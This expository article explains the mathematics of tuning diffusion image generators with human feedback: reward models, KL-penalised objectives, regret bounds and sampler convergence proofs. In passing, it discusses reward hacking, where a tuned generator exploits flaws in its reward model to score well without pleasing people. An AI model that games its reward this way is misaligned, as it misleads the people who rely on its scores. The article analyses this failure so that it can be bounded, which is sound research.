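# Provable guarantees for diffusion image generators tuned with human feedback

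## How human feedback tunes an image generator, and what a guarantee must bound

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise in many small steps. It starts from random numbers, and at each step a neural network, usually working from a text prompt, brings them a little closer to a picture. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E are well-known examples. Such models learn from very large collections of captioned images, and their training rewards them for imitating those images, whether or not the results please the person who typed the prompt. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints: wrong object counts and colours, blurry or broken images, and violent or explicit content.

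Developers therefore add a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample images, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the generator is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. This can fail in two ways. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a generator trained too hard on its scores may produce images that score well but look bad, which is called over-optimisation or "reward hacking". The generator may also lose what it learned before the second stage, a departure from the pretrained model called drift. A provable guarantee would be a theorem that bounds how large these failures can get under stated assumptions.

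### Noising an image and learning the score

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a title that the field shortens to DDPM. Training starts by spoiling good images. Take an image as a long vector of numbers x_0 (in Stable Diffusion, a compressed code instead of raw pixels). Each noising step shrinks the vector slightly and adds Gaussian noise z:

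x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) · z

where α_t is a fixed number just below 1. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the first t steps collapse into one. With ᾱ_t for the product α_1 α_2 … α_t and ε for a single draw of standard Gaussian noise,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised the noise variance 1 − α_t from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule √ᾱ_t ends near 0.006, so the last vector is almost entirely noise.

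The network, with weights θ, takes x_t and t as input and predicts the noise ε. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Many clean images could have led to the same x_t, so no network can predict ε exactly. The loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of ε over those possibilities.

That average has a geometric meaning. Let p_t be the probability density of images noised to level t. The score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), the direction in which noised images become more common fastest. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the link between the two, which statisticians know as Tweedie's identity. In DDPM notation it reads

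∇ log p_t(x) = − E[ε | x_t = x] / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

The proof starts from the density p_t, which is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each shrunken clean image. Differentiating p_t and dividing by p_t gives the score, which by Bayes' rule is an average over the clean images that could have produced x. A network ε_θ that predicts noise therefore also estimates the score, as s_θ = −ε_θ / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

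Generation runs the other way. Draw x_T from a standard Gaussian, then for t = T, …, 1 apply the DDPM update:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t z.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, write the same step with the score:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t + (1 − α_t) · s_θ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t z.

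Each step moves the vector towards regions where noised images are denser, undoes the shrinkage, and adds fresh noise of variance σ_t², commonly 1 − α_t. The last step adds no noise. The network also takes a text prompt c as input. The generated images have distribution p_pre, and everything below holds separately for each prompt.

### Random and deterministic samplers

As the steps become infinitely small, the noising process becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), dx = f dt + g dw, where f is the systematic pull and g is the strength of the random kicks dw. Song and colleagues generate images by running an equation of the same type backwards in time, with f − g² ∇ log p_t in place of f. They also give an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = (f − ½ g² ∇ log p_t) dt, which has no random kicks, so the only randomness is in the starting noise. If the score ∇ log p_t is exact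 and the starting noise has the right distribution, both samplers have the same distribution of images at every noise level, but they follow different paths. Lu warns against swapping one for the other without checking which quantity matters.

Reinforcement learning works by trying variations, which an SDE sampler supplies at every step, but people who use the finished model tend to prefer an ODE sampler because it is faster and more consistent. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* that the two samplers can produce different distributions of images after tuning. The proof that they agree requires the network's output at every noise level to be the score of the distribution that the sampler is passing through. The tuning objective concerns only final images, so nothing enforces this condition at intermediate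 noise levels. In one of their experiments, a text-to-image model started with an average of 0.32 on ImageReward, a reward model built from human assessments of images. After tuning, it averaged 0.92 with the SDE sampler and 0.84 with the ODE sampler. Most of the gain survived the switch, but a theorem about the SDE sampler's images does not automatically cover the ODE sampler's images that users see.

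### From human choices to a reward

Annotators usually see two images for one prompt and pick the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. As Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) set out in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, it supposes that each image x has a value r(x, c) for prompt c, and that

P(people prefer x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, c) − r(y, c)))).

If two images have equal values, each is chosen half the time. If their values differ by 1, the higher-valued image is chosen 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. Developers fit the reward model r̂ by adjusting its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of more than two images. Some reward models are fitted without comparisons. For example, the LAION aesthetics predictor, which appears in early tuning work,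 is a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings.

The formula depends only on differences in value. Adding the same constant to every image's value for a given prompt changes no choice probability, so pairwise data cannot determine that constant. The formula also assumes that one value per image describes everybody. If half the annotators strongly prefer one image of a pair and the other half strongly prefer the other, the fitted difference is zero, the same as if all of them were indifferent. Interpreting r as "the value people would assign" is therefore a modelling decision, which the theorems take as given.

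### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The generator must now be tuned to raise the expected reward of its images. Ideally, tuning would increase the probability of each image in proportion to its reward, but p_θ(x_0 | c), the probability that the generator gives to a final image, is an integral over every denoising path that could produce it, and nobody can compute it. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently found the same way to avoid computing this integral. Black, Janner and colleagues called their algorithm DDPO.

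Both treat denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and collects rewards:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image x_t.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}.
- The policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, is the Gaussian distribution from which the DDPM update draws x_{t−1}.
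- The reward is zero at every step except the last, which earns r̂(x_0, c).

The gain is that each single step has a known Gaussian density, even though the whole path's contribution to the final image does not. The gradient of the expected reward is then an average that a computer can estimate from samples:

∇_θ E[r̂(x_0, c)] = E[ r̂(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ].

The method generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes every step of a path more likely in proportion to the score of the image at its end. It needs only the reward's value, so the reward can be a black box. However, credit assignment is crude because the same final score is applied to every step in the path.

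DDPO maximises the expected reward and nothing else. It does clip each update, but clipping limits the distance from the previous version of the network, and many short moves can add up to a long one. DPOK adds a penalty for leaving the pretrained model, in the form of a KL divergence. For two distributions p and p_pre this is

KL(p || p_pre) = E_p[ log( p(x) / p_pre(x) ) ],

the average log ratio of the two densities over images drawn from p. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. Fan and colleagues wanted the divergence between final images, which is out of reach for the reason already given. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is never smaller, and penalised that sum (a path KL, whose relation to the endpoint KL matters for proofs about drift). Their training gradient also drops one term of the exact one to save computation, so even this early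 algorithm did not follow the gradient of its own stated objective.

Newer methods have replaced both algorithms but kept the decision-process view. Many newer generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity field and the sampler follows an ODE. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) converted that ODE into an SDE with the same distributions, which added the randomness that reinforcement learning needs for exploration. *Flow-Factory* (2026), a software framework, offers several such SDEs, along with algorithms that keep the ODE. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still uses a decision process with the reward on the final sample and a KL penalty at each step. These GRPO methods draw a group of images per prompt, subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. When a prompt's images all have similar rewards, this rescaling magnifies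 the small differences between them, so the effective strength of the penalty relative to the reward varies from prompt to prompt. A theorem with one fixed penalty weight therefore describes such training only roughly.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Strip away the algorithms and the goal is to choose a distribution p over images that maximises

E_p[r] − β KL(p || p_pre),

where β > 0 sets the price of leaving the pretrained model. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, state this objective and its solution, which is p_pre with each image reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

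q(x) = p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = E_{p_pre}[exp(r/β)].

This is the tilted distribution. To see that it is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x) = β log( q(x)/p_pre(x) ) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective. The p_pre terms cancel and leave

E_p[r] − β KL(p || p_pre) = β log Z − β KL(p || q).

β log Z does not depend on p, and KL(p || q) is at least zero, with equality only when p = q. So q is the unique maximiser, the maximum is β log Z, and any other distribution p falls short of it by β KL(p || q). This requires Z to be finite, which always holds when the reward is bounded.

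Suppose that for some prompt the pretrained model makes a dull image with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.09 and a striking one with probability 0.01. The reward model gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the weights exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 20.09, and Z is 1.3455.

| Kind of image | Pretrained probability | Learned reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
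|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.669 | 0.161 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Striking | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.149 | 0.720 |

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.12 to 0.63, with a KL divergence of 0.33. Striking images become about fifteen times as common, but most images are still dull. Halving β raises the factor from 20 to 403, because β sits inside an exponential, and the generator then makes mostly striking images. With no penalty, as in DDPO, the best distribution would contain only striking images. For every β, the tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so a kind of image that the pretrained model never makes stays at probability zero, however high its reward.

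### What a guarantee has to bound

Training never sees the true reward. Let r now be the value that people would assign and r̂ the reward model's estimate. Let q be p_pre tilted by r̂, since that is the target at which training aims, and let p̂ be the distribution that the fine-tuned model and its sampler actually produce. The quantity that matters is the objective under the true reward:

J(p) = E_p[r] − β KL(p || p_pre).

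Choose any other generator π as a standard of comparison. The regret is the shortfall J(π) − J(p̂). To find it, write r as r̂ + (r − r̂) and apply the formula of the last subsection to r̂, with Ẑ as its normalising constant:

J(p) = β log Ẑ − β KL(p || q) + E_p[r − r̂].

Write this line once for π, once for p̂, and subtract. The constant β log Ẑ disappears:

**J(π) − J(p̂) = E_π[r − r̂] + E_p̂[r̂ − r] + β KL(p̂ || q) − β KL(π || q).**

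This is an equality, and it assumes only that the quantities in it are finite. Each part has a plain reading.

E_π[r − r̂], the reward error on the comparison generator π, is the average amount by which the reward model undervalues π's images. If the reward model doesn't score good images highly, training doesn't push the generator towards making them.

The over-optimisation term, E_p̂[r̂ − r], is how much the reward model overvalues the fine-tuned model's images on average. It is the dangerous term because training pushes the model towards images with high r̂, and an image can have a high r̂ because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

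β KL(p̂ || q) is the failure to reach the target. It collects everything that keeps the finished generator away from q: too few training steps, a network that cannot represent the tilt, an approximate gradient, a different sampler at the end.

−β KL(π || q) only helps. It is never positive, so a proof may drop it and still have a valid upper bound.

The three-kinds example illustrates the last two. Suppose that the reward model is right, β = 1, and training stops early with probabilities 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The regret against the target q is 0.047, all of it from failure to reach the target. Against the pretrained model, the regret is 0.047 − 0.177 = −0.130, so the unfinished generator already has a higher J than the pretrained one. What a guarantee means therefore depends on the choice of π. If π is p_pre, a regret of at most zero means that tuning did not lower J. If π is the tilt of p_pre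 by the true reward, a small regret means that tuning brought J close to its maximum.

The two reward-error terms should be considered together. Adding a constant to r̂ for one prompt, which pairwise choices cannot detect, lowers E_π[r − r̂] and raises E_p̂[r̂ − r] by that constant. Only their sum is meaningful, so a bound has to control how much the reward model's average error differs between the two generators. Whether it can depends on which images the annotators saw, and the statistical theory of learned rewards addresses this question. Proofs about training address the failure to reach the target. Drift is part of J, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from p_pre. A small regret therefore does not determine how much of the total is lost reward and how much is movement away from p_pre, and bounding the movement itself takes a separate argument.

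The identity does not measure the gap between p_pre and the distribution of real images, because every term refers to p_pre. Lu attributes this gap to error in the learned score and to the sampler taking finite steps where the theory has a continuous path. Theorems about score error bound the gap for the pretrained model. Extending such a bound to the fine-tuned model takes care, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, does satisfy it, so the distance from the fine-tuned model to real images is at most its distance to p_pre plus the distance from p_pre to real images. Total variation distance is also at most √(KL/2). In the example at β = 1, this gives a bound of 0.41 on the distance between the pretrained model and the tilt, and the true distance is 0.23.

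Uehara and colleagues use p_pre for both the data distribution and the pretrained model's output distribution, explicitly assuming that pretraining has captured the data accurately. Sheng and colleagues also assume that the reference model reproduces the data distribution. Treating the two distributions as the same does not affect the derivation of the tilt, but if the pretrained model draws hands with six fingers, the KL penalty does not discourage the tuned generator from drawing them too.

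## Convergence proofs for diffusion sampling

Convergence theory bounds the distance between the distribution of images that a diffusion model generates and the distribution of real images that it learned from. It concerns the model before tuning. Its main result is that if the network estimates the score well on average, the sampler's output is close to the real distribution, however complicated that distribution is. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) proved the version of this result that most later work refines.

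### The theorem for a pretrained model

Write p_data for the distribution of real images and d for the number of coordinates in an image vector. Chen and colleagues use the noising process dx = −x dt + √2 dw and run it for a time T. The sampler goes backwards from pure noise in N steps of length h = T/N, and within each step it keeps the network's output fixed. The theorem has four assumptions:

- At every noise level the score is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving x by some distance changes the score by at most L times that distance.
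- The mean squared length of an image vector, m², is finite.
- The KL divergence from p_data to the standard Gaussian γ is finite.
- At every noise level that the sampler uses, the network's mean squared error is at most ε_score². That is, E[‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇ log p_t(x)‖²] ≤ ε_score², where x is a real image noised to level t.

Then, up to a constant factor and for small enough steps,

TV(p_pre, p_data) ≲ √KL(p_data || γ) · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + L m h) · √T + ε_score · √T.

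TV is the total variation distance. The term with e^(−T) arises because the sampler starts from an exact Gaussian, while fully noised images are only approximately Gaussian. This difference shrinks exponentially in T. The term with h is the discretisation error, which comes from taking steps of finite size. The last term is the score error, which extra steps do not reduce. Ignoring logarithms, about L²d/ε² steps reduce the first two terms to ε.

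Some earlier proofs had bounds that grew exponentially with the dimension, and some excluded distributions with well-separated clusters, which image collections surely have. Others required the score to be accurate at every point. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the training data includes few or no examples from regions where noised images are rare. They assume only that the score's average error over noised real images is small, and the training loss measures this same average.

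The Lipschitz condition is harder to justify for images. If real images lie on a thin surface in the space of all vectors, the score becomes infinitely steep near that surface. The total variation distance is then 1 for any sampler that spreads its output over the whole space. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the sampler slightly early and compare its output with slightly noised images. The theorem still holds for this comparison, but the number of steps grows with the inverse eighth power of the geometric error that the early stop introduces.

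ε_score itself is an input. Explaining why a trained network reaches a small value would take a theory of how neural networks optimise, which Chen and colleagues call "currently out of reach".

### How score error becomes a divergence between paths

The proof compares two random processes. The exact reverse process uses the true score and turns fully noised images back into real ones. The sampler uses s_θ instead. Suppose that both stand at the same point x, and let e = s_θ(x, t) − ∇ log p_t(x) be the score error there. Over a short time Δ, each process draws its next position from a Gaussian with variance 2Δ in every coordinate, and the two means differ by 2Δe. The KL divergence between Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance:

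4Δ²‖e‖² / (2 · 2Δ) = Δ‖e‖².

KL divergence adds up along a chain of steps, provided that each step's contribution is averaged over the places that the exact process visits. Adding the contributions gives

KL(exact paths || sampler paths) = ∫ E_{p_t}[ ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇ log p_t(x)‖² ] dt, with t running from 0 to T.

Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about changing the drift of a random process, makes this rigorous in continuous time. The exact process has distribution p_t at noise level t, so the right-hand side is the same kind of average squared score error that training minimises.

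Three short steps lead from there to the theorem. Because the sampler keeps the network's output fixed within a step, the proof also needs a bound on how far the true score moves during a step, and the Lipschitz condition supplies it. Discarding everything except the final image cannot increase a KL divergence, so the bound on paths is also a bound on images. Total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), and its triangle inequality brings in the error from the starting noise. (Under these assumptions the usual condition for applying Girsanov's theorem can fail. Chen and colleagues get round this with an approximation argument that yields "at most" instead of "equals", which is enough for an upper bound.)

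Putting the exact process first in the KL divergence matters because the error is then averaged over noised real images. An older proof technique instead needed the error along the sampler's own path, which the training loss does not measure.

### Fewer steps and weaker assumptions

Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, removed the Lipschitz condition while keeping the linear dependence on d. Their proof uses an exact identity for how uncertainty about the clean image shrinks as noise is removed, and this limits how fast the score changes on average along a path. Their steps become geometrically shorter near the clean end, where the score changes fastest. Li and Yan (2024), in *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions*, then proved for the ordinary DDPM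 sampler that

TV ≤ C · d · (log N)³ / N + C · ε_score · √(log N)

for a universal constant C. They assume only that the average length of an image vector is finite and at most polynomially large in N. Jain and Zhang (2025), in *A Sharp KL-Convergence Analysis for Diffusion Models under Minimal Assumptions*, reached the same order for KL divergence, which is the stronger statement, with a modified sampler.

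| Work | Sampler | Steps for total variation error ε | Smoothness assumed of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | random | L²d/ε² | L-Lipschitz |
| Benton and colleagues | random | d/ε² | none |
| Li and Yan | random (DDPM) | d/ε | none |
| Jain and Zhang | deterministic step, then a little noise | d/ε | none |

The step counts omit logarithmic factors and hold when the score error is small enough. The last three rows compare the output with slightly noised images.

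These rates are still far from practice. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works with compressed codes of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, and people commonly run it for about 50 steps. With the unspecified constant set to 1 and the logarithms dropped, the error bound d/N is about 328, but total variation distance never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 160,000 steps. Li and Yan partly explain why real samplers do better. With suitably chosen coefficients, the intrinsic dimension k, roughly the number of directions in which real images vary, replaces d in their bound. Even so, 50 steps would guarantee an error of 0.1 only if k were about 5. *Dimension-free error estimate for diffusion model and optimal scheduling* (2025) mentions rates that do not depend on dimension, but for mixtures of Gaussians. Work in 2026 has turned to "high-accuracy" samplers, whose step count grows with log(1/ε)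 rather than with a power of 1/ε. *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) and *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* (2026) both pursue this, and Lu covers a version that corrects each step by rejection sampling.

Better samplers do not reduce the score error. The squared error adds up over coordinates, so a squared error of 0.0001 per coordinate gives ε_score² = 1.64 for a Stable Diffusion latent code. By the path formula, the total variation bound is then 0.91 after one unit of noising time and above 1 after two. Benton and colleagues expect ε_score² to grow linearly with d in many cases, and warn that there may be statistical barriers to learning the score in high dimensions. The theorems are best read as descriptions of how error scales, not as guarantees for a particular generator.

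### Samplers without noise

The path argument divides by the variance of the noise, so it fails for the deterministic ODE sampler, where that variance is zero. The failure is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Li and Yan point to a known counterexample in which an accurate score on average is not enough for DDIM, the standard deterministic sampler, to converge in total variation. The bound that they quote for DDIM is of order

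d/N + √d · ε_score + d · ε_Jacobi,

where ε_Jacobi is the error in the score's derivatives. Ordinary training does not target those derivatives. A network can have a small average error and still wiggle rapidly around the true score, and a deterministic sampler can then squeeze its output into the wrong places.

Jain and Zhang avoid the problem with a sampler that takes a deterministic step past its target to a lower noise level, then adds enough noise to return to the target. The deterministic step keeps the geometric error small, and the added noise blurs the two distributions enough that a small distance between them implies a small KL divergence. According to *A Unified Kullback–Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a nearly deterministic sampler is optimal when the learned score is accurate, and a random one is preferable otherwise.

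### Why the bound does not carry over to a tuned model

Let q be the distribution of real images tilted by a reward r, and let q_t be the same distribution noised to level t. By Bayes' rule, q_t(x) equals p_t(x) times the average of exp(r/β)/Z over the clean images that could have led to x. Taking gradients of logarithms,

∇ log q_t(x) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t = x ].

Now imagine a sampler that somehow knows the reward term exactly and takes the other term from the pretrained network. Girsanov's theorem applies to it, and apart from starting noise and step size the path KL from the exact tilted process is

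∫ E_{q_t}[ ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇ log p_t(x)‖² ] dt.

The error is the same as before, but it is now averaged over noised images from the tilted distribution. Pretraining made the error small on noised real images but did not control it on the images that are most likely under the tilted distribution.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the score's mean squared error can differ between the base and tilted distributions. Suppose that, at one noise level, the base distribution is N(0, 1) and the tilt moves it to N(4, 1). Suppose also that the network's score is exact up to x = 3 and wrong by 1 beyond it, so the mean squared error equals the probability that x exceeds 3. Under the base distribution this is 0.00135, and only about one training sample in 740 falls where the score is wrong. Under the tilted distribution it is 0.84, more than 600 times as large.

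A mild tilt limits how much the error can grow. Since q_t/p_t is an average of exp(r/β)/Z, it never exceeds the largest value of exp(r/β)/Z on clean images, and the average squared error grows by at most that factor. In the example of dull, good and striking images, the factor is 15 at β = 1 and 72 at β = 0.5. In general it can reach exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward, so the bound loosens exponentially as developers weaken the KL penalty. Alternatively, if the squared error is at most B everywhere, its average under the tilt is at most its average under the base plus B times the total variation distance between p_t and q_t. For the Gaussian example this gives 0.956, close to the true 0.84. However, it requires a bound on the error at every point, the assumption that Chen and colleagues set out to avoid.

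Taking the tilt of p_pre as the target, as the regret formula does, avoids score error, but tilting magnifies the gap between p_pre and the distribution of real images. Suppose the pretrained model makes striking images with probability 0.01, their frequency among real images is 0.001, and dull images account for the difference. The two distributions are 0.009 apart in total variation. After tilting at β = 0.5, striking images have probability 0.72 under the model and 0.20 under the distribution of real images, so the distance grows to 0.52. A convergence theorem that guaranteed an error below 0.01 for the pretrained model would therefore give almost no guarantee for its tilt.

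Actual reward training has a further problem. Because it acts only on final images, the tuned network need not be the score of any noised distribution, and the quantity ε_score, which drives the whole theorem, then has no definition. Girsanov's theorem can still compare the tuned sampler with the pretrained one, if they add the same noise:

KL(tuned paths || pretrained paths) = ∫ E_tuned[ ‖s_tuned(x, t) − s_θ(x, t)‖² ] dt.

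A developer can estimate this number because both networks are available and the tuned sampler generates the paths. It is the continuous-time version of the penalty in DPOK. It measures how far tuning moved the model, but not how good the new images are.

### Exact scores at points far from the data

The theory of sampling from tilted distributions mostly assumes exact scores for the base distribution. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, study which rewards allow efficient sampling from the tilt under this assumption. They describe the effect of score errors as "an interesting open question".

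Their simplest positive result suggests why errors would matter. Let the reward be linear, so that the tilt multiplies the density by exp(⟨v, x⟩) for some fixed vector v. Noise a clean image x_0 to √(1 − σ²) · x_0 + σz, and let p_σ be the resulting density for the base. Moitra and colleagues show, by completing a square, that the score of the noised tilt is

v/√(1 − σ²) + ∇ log p_σ( x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²) ).

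So a sampler needs only the pretrained score, but must evaluate it at a shifted point. In the Gaussian example with v = 4, the noised base is N(0, 1) at every noise level. The noised tilt is centred on 4√(1 − σ²), and the shift moves the centre of the evaluation points to 4/√(1 − σ²), which is 8 when σ² = 0.75. The sampler then needs the score eight standard deviations from the middle of the base distribution, where pretraining would have had no examples, and even further out at higher noise levels. This does no harm if the scores are exact, and the algorithm then provably runs in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't cover learned scores, however, and their average error on noised real images is no reason to trust the result.

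### Tuning with a random sampler and generating with a deterministic one

One kind of error in tuned models does have a bound of its own: the disagreement between SDE and ODE samplers after tuning. Sheng and colleagues consider a family of samplers

dY = ( −f + ½(1 + η²) g² s_θ ) dt + η g dw,

in which η sets the amount of randomness. η = 0 gives the ODE, and η = 1 gives the standard SDE. The agreement between the two samplers under an exact score extends to every η. After tuning at some η > 0, the reward gap Δ_η is the absolute difference between the average reward of the SDE sampler and that of the ODE sampler, both using the tuned network.

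Sheng and colleagues first calculate the gap in one dimension, for data from N(0, 1), the reward −(x − 1)² and a tuned model that can only shift its output by a simple control. If the noising process adds noise without shrinking the data ("variance exploding"), the gap is at most 1/(2T) plus smaller terms. If it also shrinks the data ("variance preserving"), the printed theorem gives e^(−T²)/2, but the proof gives e^(−T²/2)/2. Direct calculation supports the proof, since with T = 2, η = 1 and β = 2 the gap is 0.063, compared with 0.009 from the printed formula and 0.068 from the proof. Either way, the gap vanishes as T grows. The same bounds extend to mixtures of Gaussians with identity covariances, overall mean zero and component means at right angles to the direction the reward favours.

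The theorem also states that the tuned ODE sampler gains a reward of nearly 1 over the pretrained model, but this holds only when β is close to zero. By the paper's formulas, the gain tends to 1 − (1 − a)² with a = 1/(1 + β/2), which is 0.75 at β = 2. The paper also remarks that ODE sampling after tuning never scores below the pretrained model, because the tuned weights are optimal. This claim needs more support, since the weights are optimal for the SDE sampler.

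For general data the result has two assumptions about the network and one about the reward. The network's output must be L-Lipschitz in the image and have mean squared size at most A along the sampling paths, and the reward must be L_r-Lipschitz. With the time horizon set to 1,

Δ_η ≤ L_r · C · max(η, η²) · √(1 + A),

where C depends only on L and on the largest noise strength g. The proof starts both samplers from the same noise vector and tracks the mean squared distance u(t) between them. The assumptions yield an inequality u′ ≤ a·u + b, which limits u to exponential growth. The result is a bound on the Wasserstein distance (the least root-mean-square distance over which one distribution's mass must move to become the other), and a Lipschitz reward turns distance moved into reward lost.

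This argument doesn't require the network to be the score of any distribution, so unlike the convergence theorems it covers a tuned model. But the bound has a large constant, which in the proof contains the square root of e^(cL)/(cL), where c depends on the noise schedule. For c = 1 and L = 20, this is about 4,900. Scores of real images can be far steeper. If the data lie on a thin surface, the slope across it is one over the noise variance, which is 10,000 at the first noise level of the DDPM schedule. Sheng and colleagues describe the bound as non-vacuous, which seems doubtful for image generators. The formula is also the same for a pretrained network with an exact score, whose true gap is zero. Sheng and colleagues also prove a version without the exponential for networks whose output pulls nearby paths together strongly enough. They think this condition is plausible when the images for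 one prompt form a single cluster, which looks unlikely for a prompt such as "an animal".

Lu notes that a small Wasserstein distance also does not guarantee a small KL divergence. The bound therefore covers the reward part of the true objective J but does not limit the drift of the ODE sampler's images.

The experiments are more encouraging than the constant in the bound. Sheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 training steps at η = 1, which gave the earlier example of an ImageReward average 0.08 lower with the ODE sampler. More randomness in training widened the gap to 0.11 at η = 1.2 and 0.14 at η = 1.5, as the bound suggests. The best ODE score, 0.92, came from η = 1.2, so a little extra randomness in training helped the deterministic sampler despite the wider gap. In a longer run at η = 1.2, they trained on PickScore, another model of human preferences, until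 the reward collapsed.

| Training step | Gap in ImageReward | Gap in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 0.119 | 0.146 |
| 600 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| 1,400 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 1,476 (collapse) | 0.564 | 0.907 |

According to the paper's summary, the gap between the two samplers narrows as training goes on. This is clearly true for ImageReward, but the gap in PickScore, the reward used in training, moved up and down between 0.09 and 0.18 before the collapse. In theory, the gap before tuning is zero if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small. However, the measured gap in ImageReward at step 0 was 0.160, larger than at any later point before the collapse. Finite steps and score error must account for it, so the later figures cannot isolate the mismatch that tuning creates. The jump at the collapse is also a reason for caution, because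 the two samplers agreed least when training had gone wrong.

Sheng and colleagues also tuned FLUX.1, a newer image generator, with MixGRPO, a method that mixes random and deterministic steps within each path. The gap again approached zero on the two reward models used for evaluation. At η = 1.2 the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed one, the reverse of the result with DDPO, so the sign of the gap depends on the training method. All of these scores come from reward models, so if a tuned generator has learned to exploit the reward model, the two samplers can receive nearly equal scores that people would not endorse.

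## Proofs about the optimum and about drift

Among all distributions over images, the tilted distribution has the highest expected reward minus KL penalty. Training can change the distribution only indirectly, by adjusting a network that acts one denoising step at a time, and the sampler usually starts from the same Gaussian noise before and after tuning. Stochastic control, the mathematics of steering a random process optimally, gives the best generator under these restrictions. Whether that generator's images follow the tilted distribution depends on how the penalty measures drift and on how much the final image depends on the starting noise.

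### The score as a control

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, treat the tuned score as the control. In each DDPM update, tuning replaces the old score s_old with a new one, s_new, and leaves the noise variance σ_t² alone. The mean of the next image therefore moves by (1 − α_t)/√α_t times s_new − s_old, and the KL divergence between the old and new steps follows from the formula for Gaussians with equal variance:

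KL = (1 − α_t)² / (2 α_t σ_t²) · ‖s_new(x_t, t) − s_old(x_t, t)‖².

Each step adds a penalty of β times this amount, and the reward r(x_0) comes at the end. The best control maximises the expected reward minus the total penalty.

The penalty for a correction depends on the denoising step. On the DDPM schedule with σ_t² = 1 − α_t, changing the network's noise prediction by a vector of length 1 incurs a penalty of 0.010β at step 1,000, where generation starts, and 0.27β at step 2, near the finished image. At the last step σ_t is zero, so any change incurs an infinite penalty. Han and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every step adds some noise.

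### The value function

Working backwards from the finished image solves the problem. Let V_t(x) be the best obtainable future reward, net of penalty, from the partly denoised image x at noise level t. At the end, V_0 = r. At an earlier level, the generator must choose a distribution p for x_{t−1} that maximises E_p[V_{t−1}] − β KL(p || p_pre(· | x_t = x)). This is the penalised objective again, with V_{t−1} in place of the reward, so the best p is a tilt and the maximum is the log of its normalising constant:

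V_t(x) = β log E_pre[ exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β) | x_t = x ].

This is the soft Bellman recursion. Substituting it into itself down to level 0 gives

V_t(x) = β log E_pre[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t = x ],

an average over the images that the pretrained model would make from x.

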